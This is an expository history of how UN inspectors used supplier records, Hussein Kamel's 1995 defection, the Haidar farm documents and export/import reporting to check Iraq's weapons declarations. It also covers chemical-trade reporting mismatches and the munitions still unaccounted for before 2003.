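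Supplier records were of little help here because the programme bought through other organisations, so the company that sold it magnets might never have heard of Rashdiya. Stemmler had repaired test equipment there, but in 1990 he told German authorities and journalists that the site was in south-eastern Baghdad. His Iraqi hosts had driven him there by a roundabout route.

Iraq's most urgent nuclear project gave suppliers even less to report. After the invasion of Kuwait, Hussein Kamel ordered a crash programme to build a bomb from the fuel for Iraq's research reactors. France and the Soviet Union had supplied this fuel openly years earlier, and some of it contained uranium enriched enough for a weapon. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards, regular inspections to check whether a country has diverted civilian nuclear material. Iraq planned to extract the uranium chemically and make a single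 weapon in 1991, but the bombing that January stopped the work before Iraq had extracted any. Iraq revealed the plan to the IAEA in August 1995, after Kamel's defection.

The material balance could not have exposed this plan, because Iraq had not yet used any of the fuel for a bomb and none was missing. The suppliers had records of the fuel, Iraq had declared it, and inspectors could count it, as they did after the war. In November 1991 the IAEA flew 78 unused fuel assemblies back to the Soviet Union.

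New imports would not have given much warning either, because Iraq already had the uranium, which is usually the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Inspectors would have needed to learn of Kamel's order, question the chemists or find the equipment for extracting the uranium. The IAEA made a regular safeguards inspection in November 1990, while the crash programme was under way. If Iraq had begun to process the fuel after the inspectors left, they could not have detected this from the accounts until their next visit.

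## Hussein Kamel's defection and the Haidar farm documents

On the night of 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamel left Iraq for Jordan with his brother and their wives, both daughters of Saddam Hussein. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, disclosed the plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel, and led inspectors to a farm where they found more than half a million pages of hidden papers. Iraq had told the inspectors most of this before Kamel met them on 22 August, though later accounts often credit him with exposing all of it.

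### From ultimatum to confession

On 17 July Saddam Hussein said in a speech that Iraq would stop cooperating with the Security Council unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions. A few days later his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. Tariq Aziz repeated the threat to Ekeus in Baghdad on 5 August, and Ekeus passed it on to the Council on 10 August, when Kamel was already in Amman.

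*Hussein Kamil* (Woods, Palkki and Stout, 2011) quotes a Republican Guard commander who heard only "screaming, cursing, and insults" when Saddam telephoned him with the news at around noon. The official response came on 13 August, in a letter from Amer Rashid, the oil minister and former head of the Military Industrialization Corporation (MIC), which ran the weapons programmes. Rashid invited Ekeus back to Baghdad and wrote that Kamel had hidden important information by ordering technical staff not to disclose it, and not to tell Aziz or Rashid about the order. The IAEA received an identical letter. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline.

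Ekeus and the leader of the IAEA Action Team arrived on 17 August. That evening, as the United Nations reported in October, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had filled weapons with biological agents just before the Gulf War. It later gave this breakdown:

| Agent | Aerial bombs | Missile warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | 100 | 13 |
| Anthrax | 50 | 10 |
| Aflatoxin | 16 | 2 |
| **Total** | **166** | **25** |

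Iraq said it had sent these weapons to four sites in early January 1991 and kept them there throughout the war. It now dated its biological weapons policy to 1974 and declared more agents, including ricin and a fungus that ruins wheat. The newly declared sites included a plant at Daura that made foot-and-mouth vaccine. Iraq said it had used the plant's fermenters to make about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in the ten weeks or so before the war. The companies that had equipped Daura could have told inspectors only that they had supplied a vaccine plant. UNSCOM warned that it had only Iraq's word for the whole account.

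Over the next two days Iraq admitted making its own Scud-type engines and told the IAEA about the crash programme. It gave the agency some papers, including a 198-page progress report on weapon design. But on 20 August, as Ekeus prepared to leave, he complained publicly that he had not received a single document that could help verify the new information.

Shortly afterwards Rashid asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that, Rashid said, had belonged to Kamel. The inspectors found shipping containers of equipment there. In a locked chicken house they found wooden and metal boxes full of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes, photographs and prohibited components. They moved everything to their centre in Baghdad.

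### Did Kamel hide it all himself?

Blaming Kamel let the government replace its false declarations without admitting that it had lied. But the concealment continued after he left, which suggests that he had not ordered it alone. Officials were still defending their false chemical declaration in September, and in December the United Nations reported that some Iraqi experts still denied knowing about a subject until inspectors showed that they already had evidence.

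The government's private discussions do not support the story either. The Iraqi Intelligence Service's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995), a top-secret paper from the end of August, lists nine things Kamel had done wrong, such as building up a circle of officials loyal to himself and wasting money on two-level bridges. The list does not mention hiding weapons information. This omission is not conclusive, because the committee that drew up the list was mainly interested in why he had fled and what the Americans would do next. Still, if he had deceived the whole leadership about its weapons for four years, one would expect the list to include it.

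Kamel told Ekeus that the accusation was a joke, as was the claim that the documents had been hidden on his farm. He had an obvious reason to deny both. When the IAEA's representative asked why Iraq had concealed the centrifuge site at Rashdiya, Kamel answered that it was "the strategy to hide", which suggests that he knew the concealment policy well. He was probably one of several people who ran it.

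### What the boxes contained

Estimates of the size of the cache vary widely. UNSCOM first counted well over half a million pages. A joint team then spent three weeks on an inventory, and in October the IAEA put the total at about 689,000 pages, 80 per cent of them (about 550,000) nuclear, according to the United Nations' *Note du Secrétariat* (1995). By December the IAEA's count was almost a million pages, including papers Iraq had handed over during the August talks, according to a letter the United Nations circulated. UNSCOM later spoke of "millions of pages" from the farm.

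The papers from the talks would account for the difference only if Iraq had handed over some 400,000 pages, far more than the agency described. Printouts from microfiches and disks might explain part of the difference. The October figure seems the safest one to use for the farm documents, because it came from an inventory of what the inspectors found there.

Accounts of what the papers proved are similarly confused. In *Iraq's germ war secrets found at farm*, Cockburn (1995) described 147 boxes of documents on germ warfare and said they showed that Iraq had loaded biological agents into 191 weapons. But most of the papers were about nuclear work, and 191 is the sum of the 166 bombs and 25 warheads that Iraq had described three days before anyone opened the boxes. In *a defector's revelations*, a set of interviews from the American television series Frontline, the reporter Barton Gellman said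 that the biological papers covered only research, not putting agents into weapons. The number therefore almost certainly came from Iraq's spoken account.

After the discovery, Iraq admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had told the directors of its weapons sites to protect their important documents. The directors understood this to mean papers on production technology. They packed the papers quickly, and men from the special security organisations collected them without written orders or receipts. Iraq had previously claimed that it destroyed all such documents that year.

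This origin helps to explain why the boxes held mostly technical reports and drawings, with few purchasing papers, since someone who hopes to restart a weapons programme needs instructions more than old invoices. There were some supplier catalogues, and the accounts of the Muthanna chemical weapons plant revealed $100 million in undeclared purchases. But UNSCOM found nothing from the MIC's headquarters or the Ministry of Defence, and it believed Iraq still held more papers on production, purchasing networks and sources of supply.

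Some of the other gaps are harder to explain. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents* (2008) reproduces a briefing that UNSCOM gave the Security Council some years after the discovery. By then inspectors had established that the boxes lacked drawings showing how a Scud's parts fit together, detailed recipes for chemical agents, and any meaningful papers on biological weapons, as opposed to research. The site directors had orders to save the drawings and recipes. Either they had not packed them, or someone had taken them out or stored them elsewhere.

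Iraq had kept some of its purchasing papers elsewhere. In November 1995 it supported a new missile declaration with contracts, offers, orders and minutes of meetings with its main foreign suppliers. In March 1998, inspectors found a record of a February 1993 meeting at a factory that had made missile launchers. The factory had agreed to move its sensitive documents to "alternative sites" and destroy "soiled" ones, except for those of its commercial section. Iraq said the factory had given up all its relevant papers by October 1991. UNSCOM told the Council that commercial papers had been among the most useful documents it obtained, because inspectors could use a contract to trace imports and often to infer what a programme was for.

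### Ten days at the farm

Iraq had almost two weeks between Kamel's departure and Ekeus's visit to decide what the inspectors would find. Cockburn reported that the boxes looked surprisingly clean for a chicken farm. A gardener told an Arabic-speaking member of the team that special forces had brought the boxes on 10 August.

UNSCOM also had aerial photographs, which showed about ten containers between two sheds on 26 July. Iraq said they were for the potato harvest, but pictures from other years showed none. On 9 August the containers were gone, trucks were coming and going, and boxes and crates were stacked near where inspectors later found the documents. By 19 August the trucks had left. The farm's manager said that the Special Security Organization had detained him on 9 August.

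Iraq replied that the MIC's own security staff had arrested the manager and investigated the farm. If so, they had learned of the documents on 9 August and did not report them until late on the 18th. UNSCOM asked for the investigation file, and Iraq then said there had been no investigation.

UNSCOM suspected that the Special Security Organization had collected papers from hiding places around Baghdad, including the homes of senior officials, and sorted them into those it would hand over and those it would keep. High-level defectors had told inspectors about the hiding places. Kamel had similarly told them in 1995 that MIC employees had been asked to take documents home.

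But UNSCOM acknowledged that it did not have strong evidence for this account. The trucks could have been taking papers away as well as bringing them. It is also unclear why UNSCOM saw no containers in the photograph of 19 August but found several at the farm the next day. Someone may have brought them back overnight, or the briefing may have referred only to the ten containers from July.

Iraq could easily have removed papers in the time it had, but it could not have forged 689,000 pages. Many of the pages it left, especially those on VX, were also damaging to Iraq. Inspectors therefore had good reason to trust most of the documents they found, but not to draw conclusions from missing documents.

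### Checking the farm papers against outside records

One of the farm papers was a one-page memo from Iraqi intelligence, dated 6 October 1990, about an apparent offer of nuclear weapon designs from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Its authenticity was still in doubt years later, and a single page is much easier to forge than a whole archive. Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* describes later evidence about Khan. Libya reportedly told investigators that it had obtained weapon design information, probably from Pakistanis, and in January 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that Khan's middlemen had offered his services to Iraq. This evidence makes the offer much more believable, though it does not prove that the memo is genuine.

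Inspectors could also learn from the papers what they had missed abroad, as they did from the Muthanna accounts. In the nuclear field, Iraq's new disclosures largely supported what the IAEA had learned from suppliers. The agency reported that information from its September 1995 inspection had clarified and confirmed parts of the network that bought equipment for the centrifuge programme.

With two incomplete lists, inspectors can even estimate how much is missing from both. Suppose suppliers' files show 60 contracts, the buyer's papers show 80, and 40 contracts appear in both. The suppliers' files then cover half of the contracts in the buyer's papers. If they also cover half of all the contracts, the total is:

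**60 × 80 ÷ 40 = 120 contracts**

The two lists together contain 100 different contracts, so about 20 are missing from both.

This estimate is reliable only if the two sets of gaps are unrelated, and in Iraq they were probably related. A very incriminating deal would have given the seller a reason to withhold its file and Iraq a reason to remove its own copy from the boxes. In that case, more than 20 contracts would be missing.

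### The interview in Amman

On his way back to New York, Ekeus stopped in Jordan to see Kamel. They met on the evening of 22 August, joined by Professor Zifferero of the IAEA, UNSCOM's missile expert Nikita Smidovich and an interpreter from the royal court. Smidovich's notes of the three-hour conversation survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995).

Kamel gave the inspectors new leads. He said Iraq's special guards were hiding two Russian missile launchers, one of them in pieces, in the same place as computer disks from the nuclear programme. He said missile blueprints were also in safe keeping. He expected the inspectors to have "a new war of searches".

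Kamel added less about biological weapons, partly because of how Ekeus questioned him. Ekeus told him that Iraq had filled bombs in December 1990, and Kamel agreed. When Kamel said there had been very few missile warheads, Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed again. Because Ekeus had supplied the number, which Iraq had given him five days earlier, Kamel's answer only weakly confirmed it.

Hussein Kamel was wrong about several other points or could not remember them. He denied a crash programme to use reactor fuel, although Iraq had just described one to the IAEA with supporting documents. He did not recall Iraq resuming chemical weapons production before the Gulf War, though Iraq later admitted making 1.5 tonnes of VX in 1990. He also thought there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, but by October Iraq had admitted to three.

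Suppliers' information helped the inspectors check what Kamel said. When he claimed that Rashdiya, not Al Furat, was the only centrifuge site, Zifferero replied that Interatom had admitted working on the Al Furat factory. Kamel then explained that Al Furat was for large-scale production and Rashdiya for design. When he asked whether the inspectors knew that Iraq had ordered gyroscopes in Britain, Smidovich could already name the middleman, his company and the main British manufacturer.

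The inspectors also used Kamel to check documents. Zifferero showed him the first page of a paper faxed in April and connected with Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist. Kamel said it was false and full of mistakes, and Zifferero agreed. The Independent had reported that the IAEA could not authenticate papers that Hamza had apparently faxed to a British newspaper. Kamel's opinion was useful but not impartial, since he also called Hamza "a professional liar".

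### What prompted each disclosure

The dates rule out some explanations. The table gives the most likely cause of each of Iraq's main disclosures.

| Disclosure | Date | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| German materials for centrifuges | January 1992 | Supplier data |
| Offensive biological programme | 1 July 1995 | Growth media evidence and hope of sanctions relief |
| Filled biological weapons | 17 August 1995 | The defection |
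| Crash nuclear programme | 17–20 August 1995 | The defection |
| Iraqi-made missile engines | 18–19 August 1995 | The defection |
| Industrial production of VX | September 1995 | Farm documents |

The August disclosures came before the inspectors had spoken to Kamel or seen the farm, so neither his testimony nor the documents can have led to them. Iraq presumably made them because it feared what he might say. It may even have disclosed things he would not have mentioned, since he denied the crash programme when the inspectors asked about it.

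UNSCOM and Gellman disagreed about how much of this was new. In December UNSCOM told the Council that the disclosures had confirmed what it had long believed. This claim was fair for the existence of the biological programme, which UNSCOM had detected by April. For VX, it is hard to reconcile with the June 1995 report, in which UNSCOM played down the remaining uncertainties. Gellman said the revelations went beyond UNSCOM's worst fears. That is closer to the truth for the filled warheads, although Ekeus had already pressed Iraq on 1 July to say whether it had put its agents into weapons.

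The inspectors might eventually have learned more from suppliers, since they were still questioning governments when Kamel defected. UNSCOM said that without Iraq's admissions it would have needed long investigations, including into Iraq's foreign purchases. But investigating purchases could hardly have revealed the filled weapons, because Iraq had filled them itself at Muthanna.

UNSCOM might also have run out of time. The journalist Robin Wright told Frontline that the crisis might have ended in 1995 if Kamel had stayed in Iraq. That seems too strong, since UNSCOM already doubted the new biological declaration. But Iraq's deadline was only three weeks away, and Richard Haass of the Brookings Institution recalled some people saying that the inspectors had nothing left to find, an argument the defection ended for the time being.

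### What Kamel said about the remaining weapons

When Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, Kamel replied that "nothing remained". He later said the same of every kind of weapon, and that he himself had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed. He said that no missiles were left, but that Iraq had kept the blueprints and moulds for making them and had hidden the launchers as a first step towards resuming production.

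UNSCOM had reasons not to take his word for this. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after inspections began, then that it had destroyed them before. He was also wrong about other matters. But a defector who wanted foreign support had more to gain by exaggerating Iraq's arsenal than by denying that it existed. According to Cockburn, Kamel had claimed that Iraq had been within months of building a nuclear device, which United Nations officials did not believe. His statement that the weapons were gone therefore deserved more weight than his larger claims.

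Ekeus suggested meeting Kamel again after the inspectors had studied the farm documents. But Kamel grew unhappy in Jordan, and six months after defecting he accepted Saddam's promise of safety and went home. He was killed within days, along with his brother, father, sister and her children. The inspectors could no longer ask him to clear up the contradictions.

On 7 October 2002 President George W. Bush said in a speech that Kamel's defection had forced Iraq to admit producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents. Iraq did declare those quantities after Kamel left, but it had already admitted the biological weapons programme. FAIR, an American media-criticism group, found that officials often cited Kamel when they listed the weapons Iraq had made before 1991, without adding that he said Iraq had destroyed them. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* made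 the same criticism of Colin Powell, the secretary of state. FAIR itself wrongly said that Kamel had carried the documents out of Iraq.

His statement became widely known only shortly before the invasion of March 2003. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, discussed a *Newsweek* report that Kamel had told the CIA, British intelligence and the inspectors that the chemical and biological weapons no longer existed. The governments preparing for war had therefore known of his claim for more than seven years.

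The CIA reviewed its mistakes in a secret January 2006 paper, which the National Security Archive (2012) later obtained. The review found that analysts had not seriously considered whether Iraq had changed its behaviour, and that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate. In a passage that Time reprinted, it concluded that Iraq's leaders had apparently panicked when the first inspections proved more intrusive than they expected. They had secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence of it.

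## Making exporter and importer report the same shipment

While inspectors were still tracing Iraq's old purchases, the Security Council set up a system to record new ones in advance. From October 1996, Iraq had to notify the inspectors of each dual-use item it planned to import, and the exporting country's government had to report the same shipment separately. If both complied, inspectors no longer had to find the seller years later and persuade it to open its files. By the end of 1998, inspectors had found no sign that Iraq was using its declared imports for banned weapons. But Iraq also bought goods it did not declare, and figures from the chemical trade suggest that even honest governments' reports often disagree.

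### How the mechanism worked

The Council unanimously approved the export/import mechanism in Resolution 1051 on 27 March 1996, according to UN (1996). The rules are set out in the UN Security Council's *Letter Dated 7 December 1995* (1995). The mechanism was not a licensing system, and for most goods the inspectors could not veto a sale. A typical import was supposed to go through five steps:

1. Iraq gave the inspectors' centre in Baghdad a notice that identified the supplier, the goods, the end user and the expected shipping date. For biological items it had to do this at least 60 days ahead, as Pearson (1998), in *Article III*, explains.
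2. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York gave the transaction a unique number, which Iraq passed on to the supplier.
3. The supplier's government sent the joint unit its own notice, with the same number, before the goods left.
4. The joint unit compared the notices with each other and with what inspectors already knew from Iraq's declarations and from site visits.
5. When the goods arrived, inspectors could tag the equipment, add it to the records of the site where Iraq had said it would use it, and return later to check that it was still there.

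The joint unit could use the shared number to match two notices even if the buyer and seller had described the goods differently. Vague descriptions had made Iraq's handwritten list of letters of credit hard to use. Iraq also had to keep the contracts, shipping papers and letters of credit for each import, and send copies with the goods to their destination.

UNSCOM rewrote its lists of notifiable goods so that customs officers would know exactly which items to report. It wanted import monitoring to focus on things Iraq could not make for itself, and inspections inside the country to focus on technologies Iraq had already mastered (UN, October 1995).

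Exporting governments had to report only the items that the lists specifically identified, while Iraq also had to report items that fell under more general descriptions. Some Iraqi notices would therefore have had no matching notice from an exporting government even if everyone had followed the rules.

If inspectors found an item in Iraq that Iraq should have reported but had not, they would presume it was for prohibited purposes and could dispose of it. If Iraq was importing more of something than its civilian users needed, the joint unit would first tell it to stop, then advise all states not to agree to new sales. An order like the 39 tonnes of growth media would probably have triggered these steps while much of it was still abroad.

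Goods in transit were harder to control. Customs offices do not usually count goods that are only passing through as imports, and the exporter's papers might give the transit country as the destination. The rules required a transit country to notify the joint unit if it learned the goods were really going to Iraq, but Iraq's brokers and front companies had worked to keep transit countries from learning this.

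### The British growth media licences

Britain issued nine licences for growth media under the mechanism between February 1997 and January 1998, the trade minister Barbara Roche told Parliament in a written answer in March 1998 (Hansard, 1998). For each licence, the government confirmed that the supplies were for medical purposes and notified both the joint unit and the sanctions committee. Six licences were for United Nations bodies, including one for the IAEA, which wanted three litres for a project on cattle disease. The other three were for an Iraqi state company that distributed medicines, according to a separate answer (Hansard, 1998).

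Eight of the licences each covered at most 40 kg or a few litres. The ninth, issued to supply hospital laboratories through the state company, covered 1,670.7 kg. By Iraq's own earlier figures, that was more than eight years' supply for its hospitals, which made it suspicious by the same test that had exposed the 1988 imports.

There could have been an innocent explanation, such as hospitals restocking after years of sanctions or the earlier figure for their use being too low. But unlike in 1988, inspectors could learn the quantity, the buyer and the intended use before the powder left Britain, and could then ask to see it in Iraq.

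Even so, inspectors would have found the powder hard to follow after it arrived. The buyer was a distributor, so they would have had to trace the powder from the distributor's stores to individual laboratories and compare each laboratory's deliveries with the number of tests it performed. Iraq had "recreated" documents for this stage of distribution in its earlier account of the missing 17 tonnes.

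The large licence, issued in July 1997, expired before the exporter shipped the goods, and Britain issued a replacement that December. Anyone who added up the licences could have counted the same order twice and concluded that Britain had sent 3.3 tonnes. Iraq's notice would also have had no matching delivery for about five months, although nobody had done anything wrong.

Britain's records from before the mechanism were much less complete. Roche's department identified 30 earlier licences for growth media, but its database did not record all the goods on every application. To be sure it had found them all, officials would have had to read the paper files on the nearly 3,000 licences for Iraq that the department had issued since August 1990. On 18 April 1995, eight days after UNSCOM reported on the missing growth media, Britain issued more than a dozen identical licences, each for 181.5 kg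 of growth media for cholera control. Together they allowed the export of over two tonnes, but it is unclear how much the exporters shipped.

### What it found and missed

By April 1997 the joint unit had handled about 30 transactions involving some 80 notification forms, according to Pearson. One transaction could involve several forms because an order could contain items with different delivery dates. The numbers were small because sanctions still blocked most trade, so the mechanism never had to handle the imports of a normal economy.

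UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import in a banned programme between 1996 and the inspectors' departure in 1998. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears, because inspectors were most likely to check declared goods. Iraq would have had good reason not to declare equipment it wanted for a secret project. But the result does suggest, as Pearson concluded, that the mechanism made it possible to sell sensitive goods to Iraq for civilian use without much risk.

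In the same period, inspectors noticed several cases of Iraqi facilities buying dual-use goods outside the mechanism. Iraq said the goods had come from private traders on the "local market". A trader could import goods without telling the foreign seller where they were going, and a government could not report a sale to Iraq that it did not know about.

After the inspectors left, exporting governments kept sending notices but Iraq stopped. Iraq still prepared its notices from 1999 to 2002, and it gave them to UNMOVIC shortly before inspections resumed, along with totals for the period. Its failure to send them earlier was therefore part of its general refusal to cooperate and did not mean that it was hiding those particular shipments.

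The most serious purchases were outside the system. Iraq imported at least 380 SA-2 missile engines through a state trading company, a private Iraqi company and a foreign one. It used them to produce the Al Samoud 2 missile. UNMOVIC ruled in February 2003 that the missile was prohibited. The same state company arranged to buy gyroscopes and other guidance equipment through two foreign private firms. UNMOVIC pieced together the network behind such purchases from Iraq's declarations, inspections, interviews and data recovered from Iraqi computers. Comparing notices can expose a party that fails to report a sale only if the other party reports it.

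Iraq also bought corrosion-resistant chemical equipment and DNA sequencers without United Nations approval, but UNMOVIC found that it had used them for permitted work. Iraq declared most of its unauthorised chemical and biological purchases in October 2002. The presumption that unreported goods were for weapons was correct for the engines, but inspectors who relied on it alone would have misjudged the sequencers.

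### How often honest reports disagree

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has a much larger system of two-sided reporting. Each year, its members declare their trade in listed chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. The convention sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses except as weapons, while those in Schedules 2 and 3 have more industrial uses.

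Member states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold in 2023, and the exporter's and importer's figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70 per cent (OPCW, 2025). The rate was almost the same in 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers did not match, or 71 per cent, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The 2023 mismatches involved 89 countries, and it is very unlikely that so many were secretly diverting chemicals.

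Under the convention, a mismatch occurs when the two declared quantities differ by more than the threshold, or when one country declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing. This could happen if one country adds up many small exports and declares the total, while its partner leaves out the same goods because each importer received too little to report.

Governments also disagreed about what counted as an import or an export. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the convention's members tried in 2008 to reduce mismatches by agreeing how to use these words in their declarations. The high rate of mismatches in later years suggests that definitions were not the only problem.

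The table gives some other likely causes, using an invented shipment of 50 tonnes from country A.

| Cause | What the exporter declares | What the importer declares |
|---|---|---|
| The ship leaves in December and arrives in January | 50 tonnes this year | Nothing this year, 50 tonnes next year |
| The goods pass through country B to country C | 50 tonnes to B | B declares nothing; C declares 50 tonnes from A |
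| The two customs offices classify the product differently | 50 tonnes of a listed chemical | Nothing, because its code is for an unlisted product |

In the first two cases, one honestly declared shipment produces two mismatches. Classification is difficult partly because there are so many chemicals. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) covers 2,236 that members have declared since 1997, with their customs codes. Late paperwork is another likely cause of mismatches, since only 76 of the 102 countries that submitted declarations for 2023 met the deadline.

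Officials also make ordinary mistakes. In the answer that named the buyers of growth media, published on 5 March 1998, the British government said it had issued eight licences "since 2 May 1998" when it meant 1997.

Reporting was much more consistent for Schedule 1 chemicals, with both governments reporting 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. These transfers are far fewer, and governments report each one individually as well as declaring them at the end of the year. For the other schedules, the OPCW compares annual totals for each pair of countries, so one wrong entry can make the two countries' figures for a whole year disagree. The Iraqi mechanism was closer to the Schedule 1 system because it also tracked individual transactions.

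### What a mismatch can prove

Suppose one transfer in 100 hides a diversion to a weapons programme, and that a diversion always causes a mismatch. If 70 per cent of honest transfers also produce mismatches, the probability that a mismatched transfer is a diversion is:

**1 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4%**

The mismatch has raised the inspectors' suspicion only from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent. If only one in 29 honest transfers went unmatched, as with the Schedule 1 chemicals, it would rise to about 23 per cent, which is still far from proof but enough to justify an inspection. To learn more from mismatches, inspectors therefore have to reduce the number of innocent ones.

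Even these figures are optimistic, because a government could declare its imports accurately and lie only about their use, and the exporter's and importer's records would still match.

A mismatch is more suspicious if an importer repeatedly declares much less than its suppliers say they sent. Shipments that cross the year-end don't explain this well, because goods missing from one year's figures should appear in the next. A mismatch is also more suspicious if the chemical is a known precursor and the quantity would be enough to make a weapon. The sellers' invoices might then show whether a transit country or a customs code caused the mismatch.

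Identifying and resolving mismatches between exporters' and importers' reports takes time, even between friendly governments. In October 2024, officials from 16 countries met in Madrid for two days to discuss how to do it, according to OPCW (2025). In Iraq, inspectors could also use the transaction number to find the relevant papers and go to see the goods.

### What the IAEA receives

The IAEA has a more limited form of two-sided reporting for nuclear equipment. Under the Additional Protocol, a safeguards agreement that most states have accepted since the agency approved its model text in 1997, governments report their exports of listed equipment and materials every three months. The importing government has to confirm a shipment only if the IAEA asks. This avoids many routine mismatches, but the agency has to decide which exports are worth checking.

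The list mainly covers equipment specially designed for nuclear work. It leaves out general-purpose machine tools like those Iraq ordered for its centrifuge factory at Al Furat, so the IAEA has to learn of such sales in other ways. Albright had earlier traced Iraq's centrifuge suppliers, and his November 2022 study *Procurement Data and Safeguards* examines the past and future use of purchasing records in nuclear inspections. The study is listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade*.

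## What missing records failed to prove

Up to 1995, inspectors correctly used gaps in Iraq's accounts to show that its denials were false. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments made the same calculation but treated the remaining gaps as evidence that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, and they were wrong. The earlier gaps had shown that Iraq was lying about its past, but not what it still had twelve years after the Gulf War.

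### What was still missing in 1999

UNSCOM issued its last full accounts in January 1999, a month after its inspectors left Iraq. Iraq had declared that it held 127,941 filled and empty munitions for chemical and biological weapons in January 1991. The inspectors listed the following as missing or uncertain.

| Munitions | What Iraq said had happened to them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Empty bombs and rockets | Melted down in secret | 15,900 |
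| Other empty munitions | Destroyed in the Gulf War | 2,000 |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | Lost shortly after the war | 550 |
| Bombs filled with biological agents | Destroyed in secret | About 100 |

Together these made up about one munition in seven, but only around 650 of them had ever contained an agent. The mustard shells were the most worrying because mustard keeps well. Inspectors recovered a dozen similar shells in 1997 and 1998 and found that the mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

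The starting figure was also in doubt. In July 1998 inspectors at the Iraqi air force headquarters found a document on the chemical bombs used in the war with Iran. It showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer bombs than it had declared, so it might have had 6,000 more at the start of 1991 than it admitted. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and refused to return it.

For the growth media, UNSCOM could only estimate how much of each main ingredient was missing and what Iraq could have made with it.

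| Ingredient | Minimum missing | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Casein | 460 kg | 1,200 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin |
| Thioglycollate broth | 80 kg | No estimate |
| Yeast extract | 520 kg | 26,000 litres of anthrax |
| Peptone | 1,100 kg | 5,500 litres of the bacterium that causes gas gangrene |

The total, a little over two tonnes, was far below the 17 tonnes of April 1995, because Iraq now said it had used most of the powder to make biological agents. The litres in the last column are upper limits, because Iraq would also have needed the other ingredients and enough fermenter time to produce them.

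Even the weights were less certain than they look. UNSCOM did not print its sum for peptone, but its other figures come close to the published result:

**1,600 kg imported − 45 kg used − 470 kg destroyed under supervision = 1,085 kg**

The inspectors could say only that the peptone they destroyed weighed between 200 and 470 kg, because Iraq had already opened and mislabelled many of the containers. If the true weight was 200 kg, the gap grows to 1,355 kg. Iraq claimed to have lost 705 kg, most of it to thieves who broke into a school where staff had stored it during the war. The inspectors had reason to think the theft had never happened, and suspected that Iraq had chosen the 705 kg figure to bring the balance to zero.

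### The list of March 2003

On 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC completed a list of unresolved questions, sorted into 29 groups. It called a question unresolved if convincing evidence was lacking or, "in a few cases", if the evidence conflicted with Iraq's account. Most entries therefore recorded claims that Iraq had not proved rather than claims the inspectors had disproved.

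The nerve agent VX was one of the conflicting cases. The main difficulty was accounting for 1.5 tonnes from 1990. Iraq said it had poured this VX onto the ground in 1991, and inspectors found chemical traces there but could not measure how much had been dumped. In February 2003 Iraq proposed a way to measure it, but UNMOVIC doubted the method would be accurate enough. A panel of experts had concluded in 1998 that Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before the Gulf War.

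Some evidence contradicted Iraq's account of its VX programme. The VX made in 1990 should have appeared in the plant's inventory of 31 December that year, but it did not. Inspectors also found a chemical used to stabilise VX spread over a wide area, although Iraq said it had used only a few grams. Tests found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads, although Iraq said it had never put VX in warheads. In a second round of tests, two laboratories found no trace of nerve agents. A third found one chemical that might have come from a nerve agent or, some experts thought, from a detergent.

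These were good reasons to disbelieve parts of Iraq's account of 1990, but they were weak evidence about its stocks in 2003. UNMOVIC itself pointed out that the important question was whether the VX had been pure enough to store. Iraq's large-scale method produced VX that had to be used within about one to eight weeks. Its researchers had made a purer kind, but UNMOVIC doubted they had made much of it before the war. If UNMOVIC was right, Iraq could have kept all its VX from 1990 and still had none that was usable twelve years later.

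The inspectors also had to check intelligence reports of new weapons work, including underground plants and biological factories on trucks. They searched the underground sites they could locate and found none of special interest, though they acknowledged they might have missed a hidden entrance. They had so far detected no banned chemical or biological activity from the four years without inspections.

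### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group published its main report in autumn 2004. Unlike the United Nations inspectors, the group could search anywhere, read captured files and question officials who no longer had a government to protect.

| Field | Weapons | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; a few old munitions survived | No credible sign that production resumed |
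| Biological | Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992 | No direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996 |
| Nuclear | Iraq had never completed a weapon | Ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
| Missiles | No evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles | Work continued on missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit |

The group looked for the stockpiles that governments had described before the war, and they were not there. It still judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and it admitted that it could not document the complete destruction of the biological weapons.

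Some missing munitions did still exist. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. All were made before 1991, and many were corroded or abandoned. An item could therefore be "unaccounted for" because Iraq had destroyed it without keeping a record, or because Iraq itself had lost track of it.

### Why the balance would not close

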